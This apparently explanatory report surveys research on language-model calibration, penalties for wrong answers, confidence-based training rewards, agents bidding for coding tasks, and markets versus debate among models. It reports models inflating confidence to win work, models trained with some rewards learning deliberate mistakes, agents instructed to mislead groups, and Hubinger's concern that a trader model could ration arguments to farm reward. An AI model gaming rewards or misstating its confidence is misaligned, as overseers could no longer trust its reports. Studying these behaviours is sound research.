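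Rewards in a prompt may affect a model's tone more easily than its ability. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes a small test in which the prompt promised GPT-OSS-20B praise either for caution or for confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 13% to 17% of its answers when the prompt praised caution, and in 4% when it praised confidence. At medium reasoning effort, accuracy was the same under both prompts. At high effort, it was 12.5 points higher with the caution prompt, a difference of only three answers out of 24.

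Penalties for wrong answers are a better test of whether models understand a stake, because the best response is easy to calculate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if its expected score, p − (1 − p)λ, is positive, which requires p to be above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 99% for a penalty of 100.

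Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models these rules, with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically said "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty, and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while a model that never answers scores zero.

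Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same pattern in ten models and also asked the models for their confidence. Varying the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 changed neither the stated confidence nor the decision to answer. Confidence should stay the same, because the penalty for a mistake doesn't affect how likely the mistake is. But the models didn't act on their confidence. GPT-5 nano gave an average confidence of 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, yet it kept answering when the confidence threshold for answering was above 90%. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

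Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. At the higher penalties, this improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 nano's rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. However, the models were so overconfident that all ten scores were still below zero, and they would have done better by never answering.

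Other studies have found closer links between what models believe and what they do. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the best models' stated probabilities predicted their choices between bets well, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues for such a link in its title. These findings may be compatible with the others, because a model could skip the questions it is least sure about without skipping more of them when the penalty rises. Until models reliably adjust to the penalty, a team should ask them for a probability and have a program decide how much to stake.

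### How good the probabilities are without a stake

A program that sets stakes needs reliable probabilities. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models 300 questions from Kalshi that settled after the models' training data ended. The models predicted yes or no and stated their confidence, with nothing at stake.

| Model | Correct (%) | Average confidence (%) | Wrong when at least 90% confident (%) |
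|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 20.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1 | 79.4 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7 | 81.7 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3 | 80.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3 | 73.7 | 14.7 |

Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time. All five models were overconfident, by 4.5 to 16 points on average. Under the Kelly rule, a bettor who is 90% confident stakes 80% of their wealth at even odds. If GPT-5.2 did this whenever it was 90% confident, it would win nearly three out of four bets but lose about 2% of its wealth per bet in the long run.

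Nel's claim that extra reasoning makes calibration worse is less secure. It rests on GPT-5.2's calibration error of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude. (Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right, after grouping answers with similar confidence.) But the prompt asked how confident the model was that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave only one figure below 50%, so it was apparently giving its confidence in its own answer instead. If it was 90% sure of "no", the calculation treated it as 90% sure of "yes". The figures in the table seem to avoid this problem because they use each model's confidence in the answer it gave.

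A model can also give probabilities that contradict one another. Suppose reviewer A says in one conversation that a change is 70% likely to be safe, and in another that it is 35% likely to be unsafe. Someone who knew nothing about the code could sell A a contract on each outcome for a total of $1.05 and pay out $1 whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book.

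Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for such bets in the forecasts of 15 models. They showed a model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return in separate conversations. One set of answers gave a 40.00% chance of the return falling in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined, although the first two add up to 78.33%. A trader who bought a $1 contract on each narrow range and sold one on the combined range would make 3.34 cents for certain, or about 1.1 cents per contract.

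The largest guaranteed profit averaged from 0.2 cents per contract for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong if it is certain of the same wrong outcome every time.

Asking about all 14 possible events together nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions. Asking the same question five times and averaging helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. A user's remark about having savings invested in the company made the contradictions worse, but so did a remark about having had coffee that morning. The models are therefore easy to distract, and the result is weak evidence of how they respond to high stakes. If AI agents trade with one another, it would be sensible to check related forecasts for contradictions before turning them into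 prices.

### When a loss changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. When the reward depends on stated confidence, an overconfident mistake changes how the model answers later questions, but only if the mistake happens during training.

The proper scoring rules described in the first section are a natural choice of reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that rewards of this kind can be built from a range of small bets. Imagine one bet for every possible threshold t between 0 and 1. It wins 2(1 − t) if the model's answer is right and loses 2t if it is wrong, so it is worth taking only if the model's chance of being right is above t. A model that states a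 confidence of c accepts every bet up to c and declines the others. Added up over the whole range, the bets give:

- a win of 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right
- a loss of c² if the answer is wrong

*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses a reward that works like a set of bets. A model that states 70% confidence in its answer gains 0.91 if it is right and loses 0.49 if it is wrong. If it believes 70% but states 95%, it also accepts bets that need a probability between 70% and 95% to break even, and it should expect a net loss on those.

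*Beyond Binary Rewards* compared this reward with the usual one, which ignores confidence. The study trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about a set of paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs it needed. With the usual reward, the model was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. That error equals the share of questions it got wrong, which suggests that it claimed near certainty almost every time. With the betting-style reward, its accuracy was 62.1% and its calibration error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error averaged 0.21 with the betting-style reward and 0.46 with the usual one.

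*Rewarding Doubt* tests more strictly whether training can change stated confidence on its own. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered trivia questions and then stated its confidence. Training rewarded only the stated confidence, using the logarithmic score. Calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Before training, the model mostly rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10, and afterwards it used much more of the scale.

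The improvement only partly carried over to new subjects. The error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical questions, but went from 0.282 to 0.293 on common-sense questions. A simpler method, a small classifier that read the model's internal state much like Luo and colleagues' betting networks, matched the trained model on the trivia questions with an error of 0.019. It did worse than the trained model on both new sets.

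These experiments show that a reward can make a model's confidence more accurate. Nothing else in the training rewarded the models for sounding sure, so the experiments don't show whether such a reward would keep a model honest when it had a reason to exaggerate, as the agent in *The Confidence Game* did.

The squared penalty keeps a model from scoring higher by making deliberate mistakes, as the first section explained, but only if its weight is small enough. If the developers double the penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 for an honest answer and 0 for a deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that the penalty prevents this only if its weight is no more than 1. They also found that models trained with rewards that can favor deliberate mistakes sometimes learn to make them.

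Mohamadi and colleagues found that the same penalties that models ignored in a prompt changed a model's answers when used in training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult maths problems. With no penalty, it got 11.4% of them wrong and almost never said "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, it got 6.25% wrong and 87.6% right, about a percentage point fewer right than with no penalty. With a penalty of 10, it got only 2.75% wrong, but it declined to answer 34% of the problems and got about 63% right.

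A penalty can also be too high. On a set of logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether. This would be a problem for a team that wants its reviewers to report unlikely but serious flaws.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on several penalties and told it in each prompt which one applied. It became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it didn't match the models trained on one penalty each. A team that needs different levels of caution for different decisions may therefore do better with several models, or with one well-calibrated model and a separate rule for when to act.

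### Training on real events

Forecasting lets developers train a model on outcomes that nobody knew when it answered. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that does this continuously. The model searches for evidence on open questions and states a probability for each. Once the outcome is known, the model receives the negative squared error as its reward. If it doesn't give a valid probability, it receives −1, the worst possible score.

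A model rewarded for accurate forecasts can score well by copying a prediction market's price, but its forecast then adds no information to the market. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) prevents this by hiding market prices and blocking prediction-market websites during training, so the model has to rely on its own research and prior knowledge. *AlphaBet* (2026) also uses the squared error as its main reward, but applies it to a series of forecasts on the same question as the event gets closer.

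Developers can also make the reward an actual bet. In *SanSi* (2026), a model assigns a probability to each possible answer, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and in effect buys a contract that pays $1 if the answer is right, at a price equal to the probability it assigned. At a probability of 70%, it gains 30 cents if it is right and loses 70 cents if it is wrong. Training raises the probability of answers the model priced too low, because they make money, and lowers the probability of answers that lose money. On average, this changes the model in the same direction as training with the Brier score. Over three runs, accuracy was close to that of ordinary training on the correct answers (71.7% against 72.0%), and calibration error was slightly lower each time. A bet can therefore train a model well, but it has little advantage over a scoring rule when the right answer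 is known.

Models trained on outcomes may still provide information that market prices lack. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested several models on Polymarket questions by simulating the purchase of one contract per question. No model forecast better than the market overall. But on questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, the best model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, a return of about 20% after costs of one cent per trade. Where prices were close to 0 or 100 cents, the model did no better than chance.

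The simulation left out the effect of the model's own trades on prices, and it used no real money. Xu et al. (2026) note in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that another forecaster trained with Brier rewards also hasn't been tested with live money. They recommend using the same model, data and computing power to compare this kind of training with a separate program that corrects a model's probabilities afterwards. The separate program would have an advantage for a team of AI agents, because it can be updated as new outcomes arrive without retraining any of them.

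## Agents that bid for tasks

An agent can also bet on its own ability. Suppose a team has a bug to fix and several agents that could fix it. Each agent states its chance of success and the price it wants, and the team gives the job to the agent with the best offer. The team pays the agent if the fix passes the tests, and the agent pays a penalty if it fails. In principle, cheap agents get the bugs they know they can fix, and expensive agents get the rest.

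An agent that succeeds with probability p, and wins the job at price b, earns pb − penalty × (1 − p) − cost on average, because it pays for the attempt whether or not it works. The lowest price worth accepting is the one that makes this zero:

break-even bid = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

If an attempt costs 10 cents and the penalty for failure is $2, an agent with an 80% chance of success should bid (0.10 + 0.40) / 0.80, or 62.5 cents. If it wrongly estimated its chance at 95%, it would bid 21 cents and lose an average of 33 cents per job.

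If the team pays the winner its own bid, every agent will bid above its break-even price. A second-price auction pays the winner the next-lowest bid instead. The winner's own bid then has no effect on what it receives, so each agent does best by bidding its break-even price.

Language models often fail to find the best bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examined models' plans for buying items in second-price auctions, where the best bid is exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. Bidding a little less to protect a profit margin was the main plan in 63% of Gemini's cases, 38% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude's. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) found that small reasoning models picked wrong bids even from a short menu that listed each bid's chance of winning.

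### What models know about their own chances

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own performance accurately enough to bid well. It used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Six models read each task, then estimated their chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would use.

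The researchers put these estimates into the break-even formula, with a $2 penalty. In each simulated auction, a single model bid against a secret maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1, and won if its bid was lower. Because the formula set the bids, the auctions test the models' self-knowledge, not their skill at bidding or their honesty under threat of a penalty.

| Model | Average stated chance (%) | Pass rate (%) | Auctions won (%) | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
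|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 80.6 | 28.2 | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 29.3 | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9 | 80.6 | 84.6 | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 75.3 | 21.6 | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2 | 80.6 | 5.4 | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3 | 79.6 | 5.3 | $0.007 | $0.227 |

The models' pass rates differed by at most about 5 points, but their stated chances of passing ranged over more than 31 points. Only the two Claude models forecast better than they would have by giving their overall pass rate for every task.

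The models were worse at predicting their token use. Gemini predicted about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000. In a blog post about the study, *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Krishnan and Fradkin report that the median estimate was a fifth of actual use across all the models and a fiftieth for Gemini.

The GPT models, which were too cautious on easier tasks, may still underbid on harder ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder coding tasks, of which GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. When the same models reviewed the finished fixes, they estimated average chances of success of 73%, 61% and 77%, respectively. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%.

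### How overconfidence wins auctions

The formula explains most of the differences in how often the models won. Suppose three models each have an 80.6% chance of success but state different chances. Ignoring token costs, they would do as follows in the simulated auction:

| Stated chance | Break-even bid | Auctions won | Average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.2% | $1.16 | 0% | $0 |
| 80.6% | $0.48 | 52% | $0.108 |
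| 92.9% | $0.15 | 85% | $0.065 |

The overconfident model wins the most auctions but earns less than the accurate one, because it accepts jobs at prices that don't cover its failures. With this penalty, a model can win only if it reports at least a two-thirds chance of success. GPT-5.2 rarely did, so it won few auctions even though it passed as many tasks as Gemini.

Every model earned less than it would have if it had known which tasks it could solve and declined the rest. GPT-5.2 had the biggest shortfall, earning less than a cent per task when it could have earned 38.5 cents.

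Gemini's reported profit of 30.3 cents per task is hard to reconcile with a $2 penalty for failure. A model with its pass rate and average confidence should earn about 6.5 cents. To earn 30.3 cents, Gemini would have had to lose most of the auctions for tasks it was going to fail, which would have required much better forecasts than it gave. The simulation may not have charged the full penalty for failures, so the win rates are more trustworthy than the profits.

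### A live market with 50 tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models bid for 50 of the tasks and then do the work. Each model stated a price and a chance of success, p, and the operator chose the one with the highest score:

score = p × (90 − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

Here, 90 is the value of a working fix in the market's internal credits. The penalty rose with the stated chance, so an overconfident model lost more when it failed. But a higher stated chance usually raised a model's score, so overconfidence helped it get the job. If the first model failed, a different one could make a second attempt.

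| How the operator assigned the tasks | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, with a record of past performance | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 every time | 24 |

The market's first run solved five more tasks than GPT-5.2 alone, but the market could give a failed task to a different model, while GPT-5.2 could only try again itself. To separate the effect of bidding from that of having varied models, the researchers replaced the auction with a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which read about the tasks and available models and assigned the work. With this central router, the models solved 27 tasks, compared with 23 in the market's second run. The first run's lead seems to have come from having different models available, not from the bids. In the second run, Gemini won more of the work by bidding aggressively, but did it poorly.

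The two market runs followed the same procedure, but their results differed by six tasks. That difference is larger than either the market's original lead over GPT-5.2 or the router's lead over the second market. Even the evidence for variety is weak, since the router beat GPT-5.2 alone by only three tasks.

In the original comparison, the market solved 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 didn't, and GPT-5.2 solved 6 that the market didn't. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. If their results still differed on a third of the tasks, a study would need roughly 260 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points in solve rate.

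The models' tools had a much larger effect. The live market allowed only one patch per attempt. When GPT-5.2 could run tests and revise its work, it solved 37 of the same 50 tasks. In another setup with better tools and twice the time limit, it solved 35 tasks but used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the first market. A team might therefore gain more by choosing which tasks warrant an attempt that uses many tokens than by choosing which model should make an attempt that uses few.

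### Correcting bids with a track record

The record of past performance was a short note in the prompt with the model's pass rate on the other tasks, the average chance of success it had stated, and how much it had underestimated its token use. Where possible, the note included results from the same software project. One note for Claude Opus 4.5 listed a pass rate of 85.7% on 21 other tasks from the same project, compared with an average stated chance of 68.0%.

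On the 93 forecasting tasks, the note raised the average stated chance of passing from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual pass rate of 79.0%. Calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But average auction profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, and the gap to full information narrowed only from 24 to 23 cents.

Krishnan and Fradkin explain that a bidder's forecasts can be right on average but useless for assigning work, because they may not show which tasks the bidder should get. The note mostly gave models information about their overall ability, and their corrected forecasts were still slightly worse than using the overall pass rate for every task.

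The profit figures may also understate the benefit. The note shifted wins from Gemini to the OpenAI models, and Gemini had supplied about 60% of the six models' combined profit. If the simulation charged Gemini too little for its failures, it overstated the profit lost by giving Gemini less work.

Kaddour and colleagues found a similar limit. Adjusting GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates to match its results cut the calibration error of its reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment couldn't change how the model ranked the fixes. Given one successful and one failed fix, it would rate the successful one higher only about 58% of the time.

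Models can also learn from failures in the same conversation. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, though the money existed only in the prompt. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised its profits by declining more contracts as it went on, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and roughly broke even.

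Results have been better when a separate program corrects the models' forecasts. In *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), models bid for steps of a larger problem, and a program adjusted their stated confidence using results from earlier questions of similar types. The auction did better than the best single model on all five benchmarks with this adjustment, but worse on four of them without it. On visual maths problems, for example, the single model scored 53.3%, the unadjusted auction 49.3% and the adjusted one 55.3%.

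Only part of this gain came from the auction. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, half of the 3.8-point improvement came from breaking problems into steps, and the adjustment there also used feedback from the correct answers. Agora has no payments or penalties, so its results are evidence that better confidence estimates improve the choice of agent, but they don't show whether stakes would improve it.

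To be useful, an agent's record must also cover the kind of task being assigned. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed design, gives the example of one agent with a 92% success rate on 500 debugging tasks and another with only 50 debugging tasks but an 85% success rate on 30 security audits. A single overall score would favor the first agent even for a security audit.

### Payments that depend on success

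Computer scientists studied this problem long before anyone auctioned tasks to language models. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) analyzes auctions in which agents may fail at the jobs they win. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to cases where the judge of an agent's success can be wrong.

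Suppose a working fix is worth $10. Agent A has a 90% chance of success and a cost of $1, so its expected value to the team is 0.9 × $10 − $1, or $8. Agent B has a 70% chance and a cost of 50 cents, which gives $6.50. A wins the task. If its fix works, it receives $10 minus B's $6.50, or $3.50. If the fix fails, A pays $6.50. After its costs, A expects to earn $1.50, the difference between its expected value to the team and B's.

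If B claimed a 95% chance instead, it would win with a score of $9. It would then receive $2 if it succeeded and pay $8 if it failed, losing $1.50 on average. Honest reporting is therefore best, as long as agents care only about average profit, can pay what they owe, and learn nothing about their own chances from the other bids. If the judge makes mistakes, though, an agent does best by reporting its chance of satisfying the judge, which may differ from its chance of being right.

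The rule doesn't protect an agent that sincerely overestimates itself. If B really believes its 95% estimate, it will still win the job and lose money. In tests with 11 older models, Chen, Xin and their co-authors avoided this problem by training a small program to predict each model's success, instead of using the models' own estimates. Their auction had the best trade-off between cost and quality on all six sets of questions.

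Losses can also determine which agents remain in the market. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents pay for the right to take the next step on a problem, and each is then paid by the agent that acts after it. New agents with different instructions replace those that go bankrupt. A rule sets each agent's bid when it enters, so agents never assess their own chances. On a set of maths problems, a population of deliberately limited agents improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%. The reported score for the same model without those limits was 51.9%.

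*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent buys the unfinished task from the previous agent, works on it and sells it to the next. The language models stay fixed, while a small network learns from profits and losses how much each agent stakes in its bids.

In a test that required finding and combining information from several collections of documents, the market succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a single agent that used the same model and directed its own searches. With a different learning method for the bids, the market's success rate was only 40.0%. On another set of questions that required combining facts, the market and the single agent were almost equal, at 85.0% and 84.8%. The bidding networks had learned from many earlier tasks while the single agent relied on its prompt, so the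 gain on the first test may come more from the training than from the market.

The market also needs competition. In a simulated chain of translation jobs with only one possible buyer at some steps, that buyer learned to offer almost nothing. Agents earlier in the chain could no longer cover their costs and went bankrupt, so the chain stopped working. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored it. A small team with one specialist for each step would have the same problem.

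## Staked groups of models compared with votes and debate

Adding competitors to a market does little good if they all make the same mistakes. Two code reviewers built on the same language model were trained on the same text, so if one wrongly treats a function as never returning an empty value, the other probably will too. Their agreement therefore provides little more evidence than one review alone.

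This affects votes, debates and markets. The size of the effect depends on error correlation, the degree to which agents are wrong on the same questions. The correlation is 0 when knowing where one agent is wrong doesn't help predict where another will be, and 1 when the agents are always wrong together.

### How many opinions a group has

Suppose N agents each make errors with variance v, and any two agents' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of rv each, divided by N²:

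variance of the average = v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

If n agents made independent errors, the variance of their average would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would do as well as the group:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 count for 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent ones.

| Error correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 40 agents | No limit on agents |
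|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 40 | – |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

As the group grows, the effective number of agents approaches 1/r. Three agents with a correlation of 0.4 therefore have a higher effective number than forty with a correlation of 0.7.

The formula comes from survey sampling and describes an average with equal weights. Stakes could improve on equal weights by giving more weight to the agents that are right when the others are wrong, as Luo and colleagues' betting networks did. But if ten agents make the same mistake with the same confidence, they all lose about the same share of their money, and their relative influence hardly changes.

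### Ten copies of one model

Begin and colleagues built a market whose traders were all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%. The agents traded in random order with an automated market maker for three rounds per question, and saw the current price before each trade. A formula set their bets, so the experiment tests only how the market weights the agents' opinions.

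The market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone. If ten agents were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, but on many questions these ten were all right or all wrong.

The market's margin of error was 5.2 points, so it wasn't clearly worse than the single agent. The paper also gives several figures for a market with only honest agents. The main text uses 67.6%, but a table gives the same figure for a market with one misleading agent in ten. In two other experiments with ten honest agents, the figures were 68.0% and 70.4%. The safest reading is that the market did no better than the single agent.

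Adding agents didn't help either. Accuracy was 67.6% with five agents, 68.0% with ten, 66.0% with twenty and 69.6% with forty, while the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

Seeing the same prices explains only a small part of the correlation between the agents' errors. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70 among honest agents in markets that also contained misleading ones. Llama agents that answered alone, without seeing prices, still had a correlation of 0.59.

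The betting rule may have hurt accuracy too. Each agent bets a share of its money equal to its confidence in its answer minus that answer's price. Suppose four agents have $100 each and are all 95% confident, a typical level in this study. The first three agree, and their bets of $45, $27 and $19 push the price of their answer from 50% to 80%. The fourth disagrees, and because its answer is priced at only 20%, it bets $75, which lowers the price of the majority's answer to 38%. The market now favors the fourth agent's answer, which would have lost a vote three to one.

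Later trades can reverse this, but the price depends a lot on who trades last. Begin and colleagues call the rule a heuristic rather than the best strategy for this kind of market. They compared the market only with a single agent and with debate, so we can't tell whether a plain vote by the same ten agents would have done better.

### Where the shared errors come from

Developers usually finish training a chat model with preference training, which makes it more likely to write the kind of response that people or other models preferred in comparisons. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after one common form of this, direct preference optimization:

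| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9 | 78.1 |

Preference training seems to push every copy of a model toward the same answer, even when that answer is wrong. The Princeton model shows the largest increase, but the Tulu models are better evidence because the Princeton model was barely better than guessing beforehand, and guesses tend to be spread across different answers.

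This isn't a reason for a team to avoid preference training, which made the larger Tulu model 10 points more accurate. Even with fully independent errors, a majority vote of three agents with the model's earlier accuracy would have been right only 76% of the time, less often than one copy of the trained model.

Raising a model's temperature, which sets how much chance enters its choice of words, involves the same trade-off. Raising Llama's from 0.7 to 1.5 cut the correlation from 0.65 to 0.21, which raises the effective number of agents in a group of ten to 3.4. But accuracy fell from 69.5% to 61.9%, because the added disagreement came from more random mistakes.

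Mixing model families is more promising. Across Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Begin and colleagues estimate that mixing Llama and Qwen2.5 would raise the effective number of agents in a team of ten from 1.4 to about 2.3. Their estimate seems to count only pairs of different models. In a team with five agents of each, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model, so about 1.9 is more realistic.

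Giving copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The market's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a change well within the margin of error. Roles take almost no effort to try, so they're worth testing on more questions.

These models are small and old, and a test built on misconceptions probably exaggerates how often models err together. But the three models in Kota's study of settling Kalshi questions also shared many of their errors, even though they came from different developers.

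### Debate and misleading agents

Begin and colleagues also ran debates. In both the debates and the markets, they instructed some of the agents to mislead the group.

| Honest agents | Misleading agents | Market correct (%) | Debate correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2 | 67.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6 | 44.0 |

Debate did better than the market when at least half the agents were honest, but worse when most were misleading. Only the debate with a single misleading agent beat one honest agent working alone.

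The two methods differed in more than the stakes. Debaters read full arguments, while traders saw only a price. Losses reduced a trader's influence on later questions, while the debates included no record of who had been wrong. The market's lead when most agents were misleading could therefore come from giving less influence to agents that had been wrong before, and a debate that ended in a vote weighted by past accuracy might have done just as well.

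Extra rounds of thinking don't explain debate's advantage. When a single agent revised its own answers over three rounds, its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. But the same model scored only 70.2% elsewhere in the study, 6 points below that starting figure. Debate's lead over the market when one agent was misleading is about the same size, so a larger test is needed to confirm it.

### A market for arguments

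A market can also reward arguments instead of forecasts. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training two models together. One, the market maker, predicts what a human judge will eventually think about a question. The other, the trader, looks for an argument that will change the prediction as much as possible. In a code review, it might go like this:

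1. The market maker predicts that the judge will end up 60% sure the change is safe.
2. The trader points out that the new code fails on empty files. The market maker lowers its prediction to 30%.
3. The trader then shows that an earlier step rejects empty files, and the prediction rises to 80%.
4. This continues until no argument moves the prediction. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

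Training rewards the market maker for predictions close to the judge's final view, and the trader for how far each argument moves the prediction. After many questions, the market maker should learn to predict 80% at the start, because its prediction already accounts for both arguments. The developers then keep the market maker and discard the trader.

Hubinger arrived at this by imagining someone who can buy contracts and then change the probability of the event. Suppose "safe" trades at 60 cents. If this person can lower the probability to 30%, they should first buy "unsafe" at 40 cents, which will then be worth 70 cents, a gain of 75%. If they can only raise the probability to 70%, buying "safe" gains them about 17%. They will choose the action that moves the probability furthest from the price. If the price stays stable while such people are trading, it already reflects their possible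 actions. In Hubinger's proposal the actions are arguments, so a stable prediction approximates what the judge would believe after hearing everything that could change their mind.

For this to work, the trader must optimize for its next move alone. If it planned ahead, it could release information in small pieces to collect more rewards. Hubinger notes that the same problem led Paul Christiano to reject an earlier scheme for buying the truth from a liar. Hubinger thinks developers could more easily check whether a model plans at all than whether its plans extend beyond a single debate.

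Hubinger also argues that the method should consider more arguments than a debate does, because the market maker has to anticipate every argument that might persuade the judge, while a debate presents the best case for only two positions. Both methods will go wrong if the judge finds false arguments more convincing than true ones. As a partial remedy, Hubinger proposes letting the trader question and inspect the earlier version of itself that made an argument, so that it can expose any lie.

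In the comments, a reader objected that market making requires more work from the judge. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters can keep splitting the list in half and picking the half they disagree about, until after ten steps they reach something the judge can check. In market making, the judge has to reach the right total from the arguments alone, which takes 1,023 additions. Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's own totals for each half. This is much shorter, but the judge then has to trust totals that nobody has checked.

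### Market making without a market

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried the exchange with existing models, without the training or a human judge. The same model played both roles. As market maker, it gave an answer with a probability. As trader, it wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible. The exchange stopped after ten answers, or once the last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of one another.

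The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and last answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Model | Average change | Worst set | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +1.7 | −0.5 | +3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | +5.9 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.8 | −3.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.2 | −3.0 | +1.1 |
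| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +5.6 | +2.5 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +10.5 | +6.3 | +19.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | +14.0 | +11.3 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | +8.3 | +2.8 | +20.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | +4.0 | +0.2 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | +6.5 | +0.4 | +13.0 |
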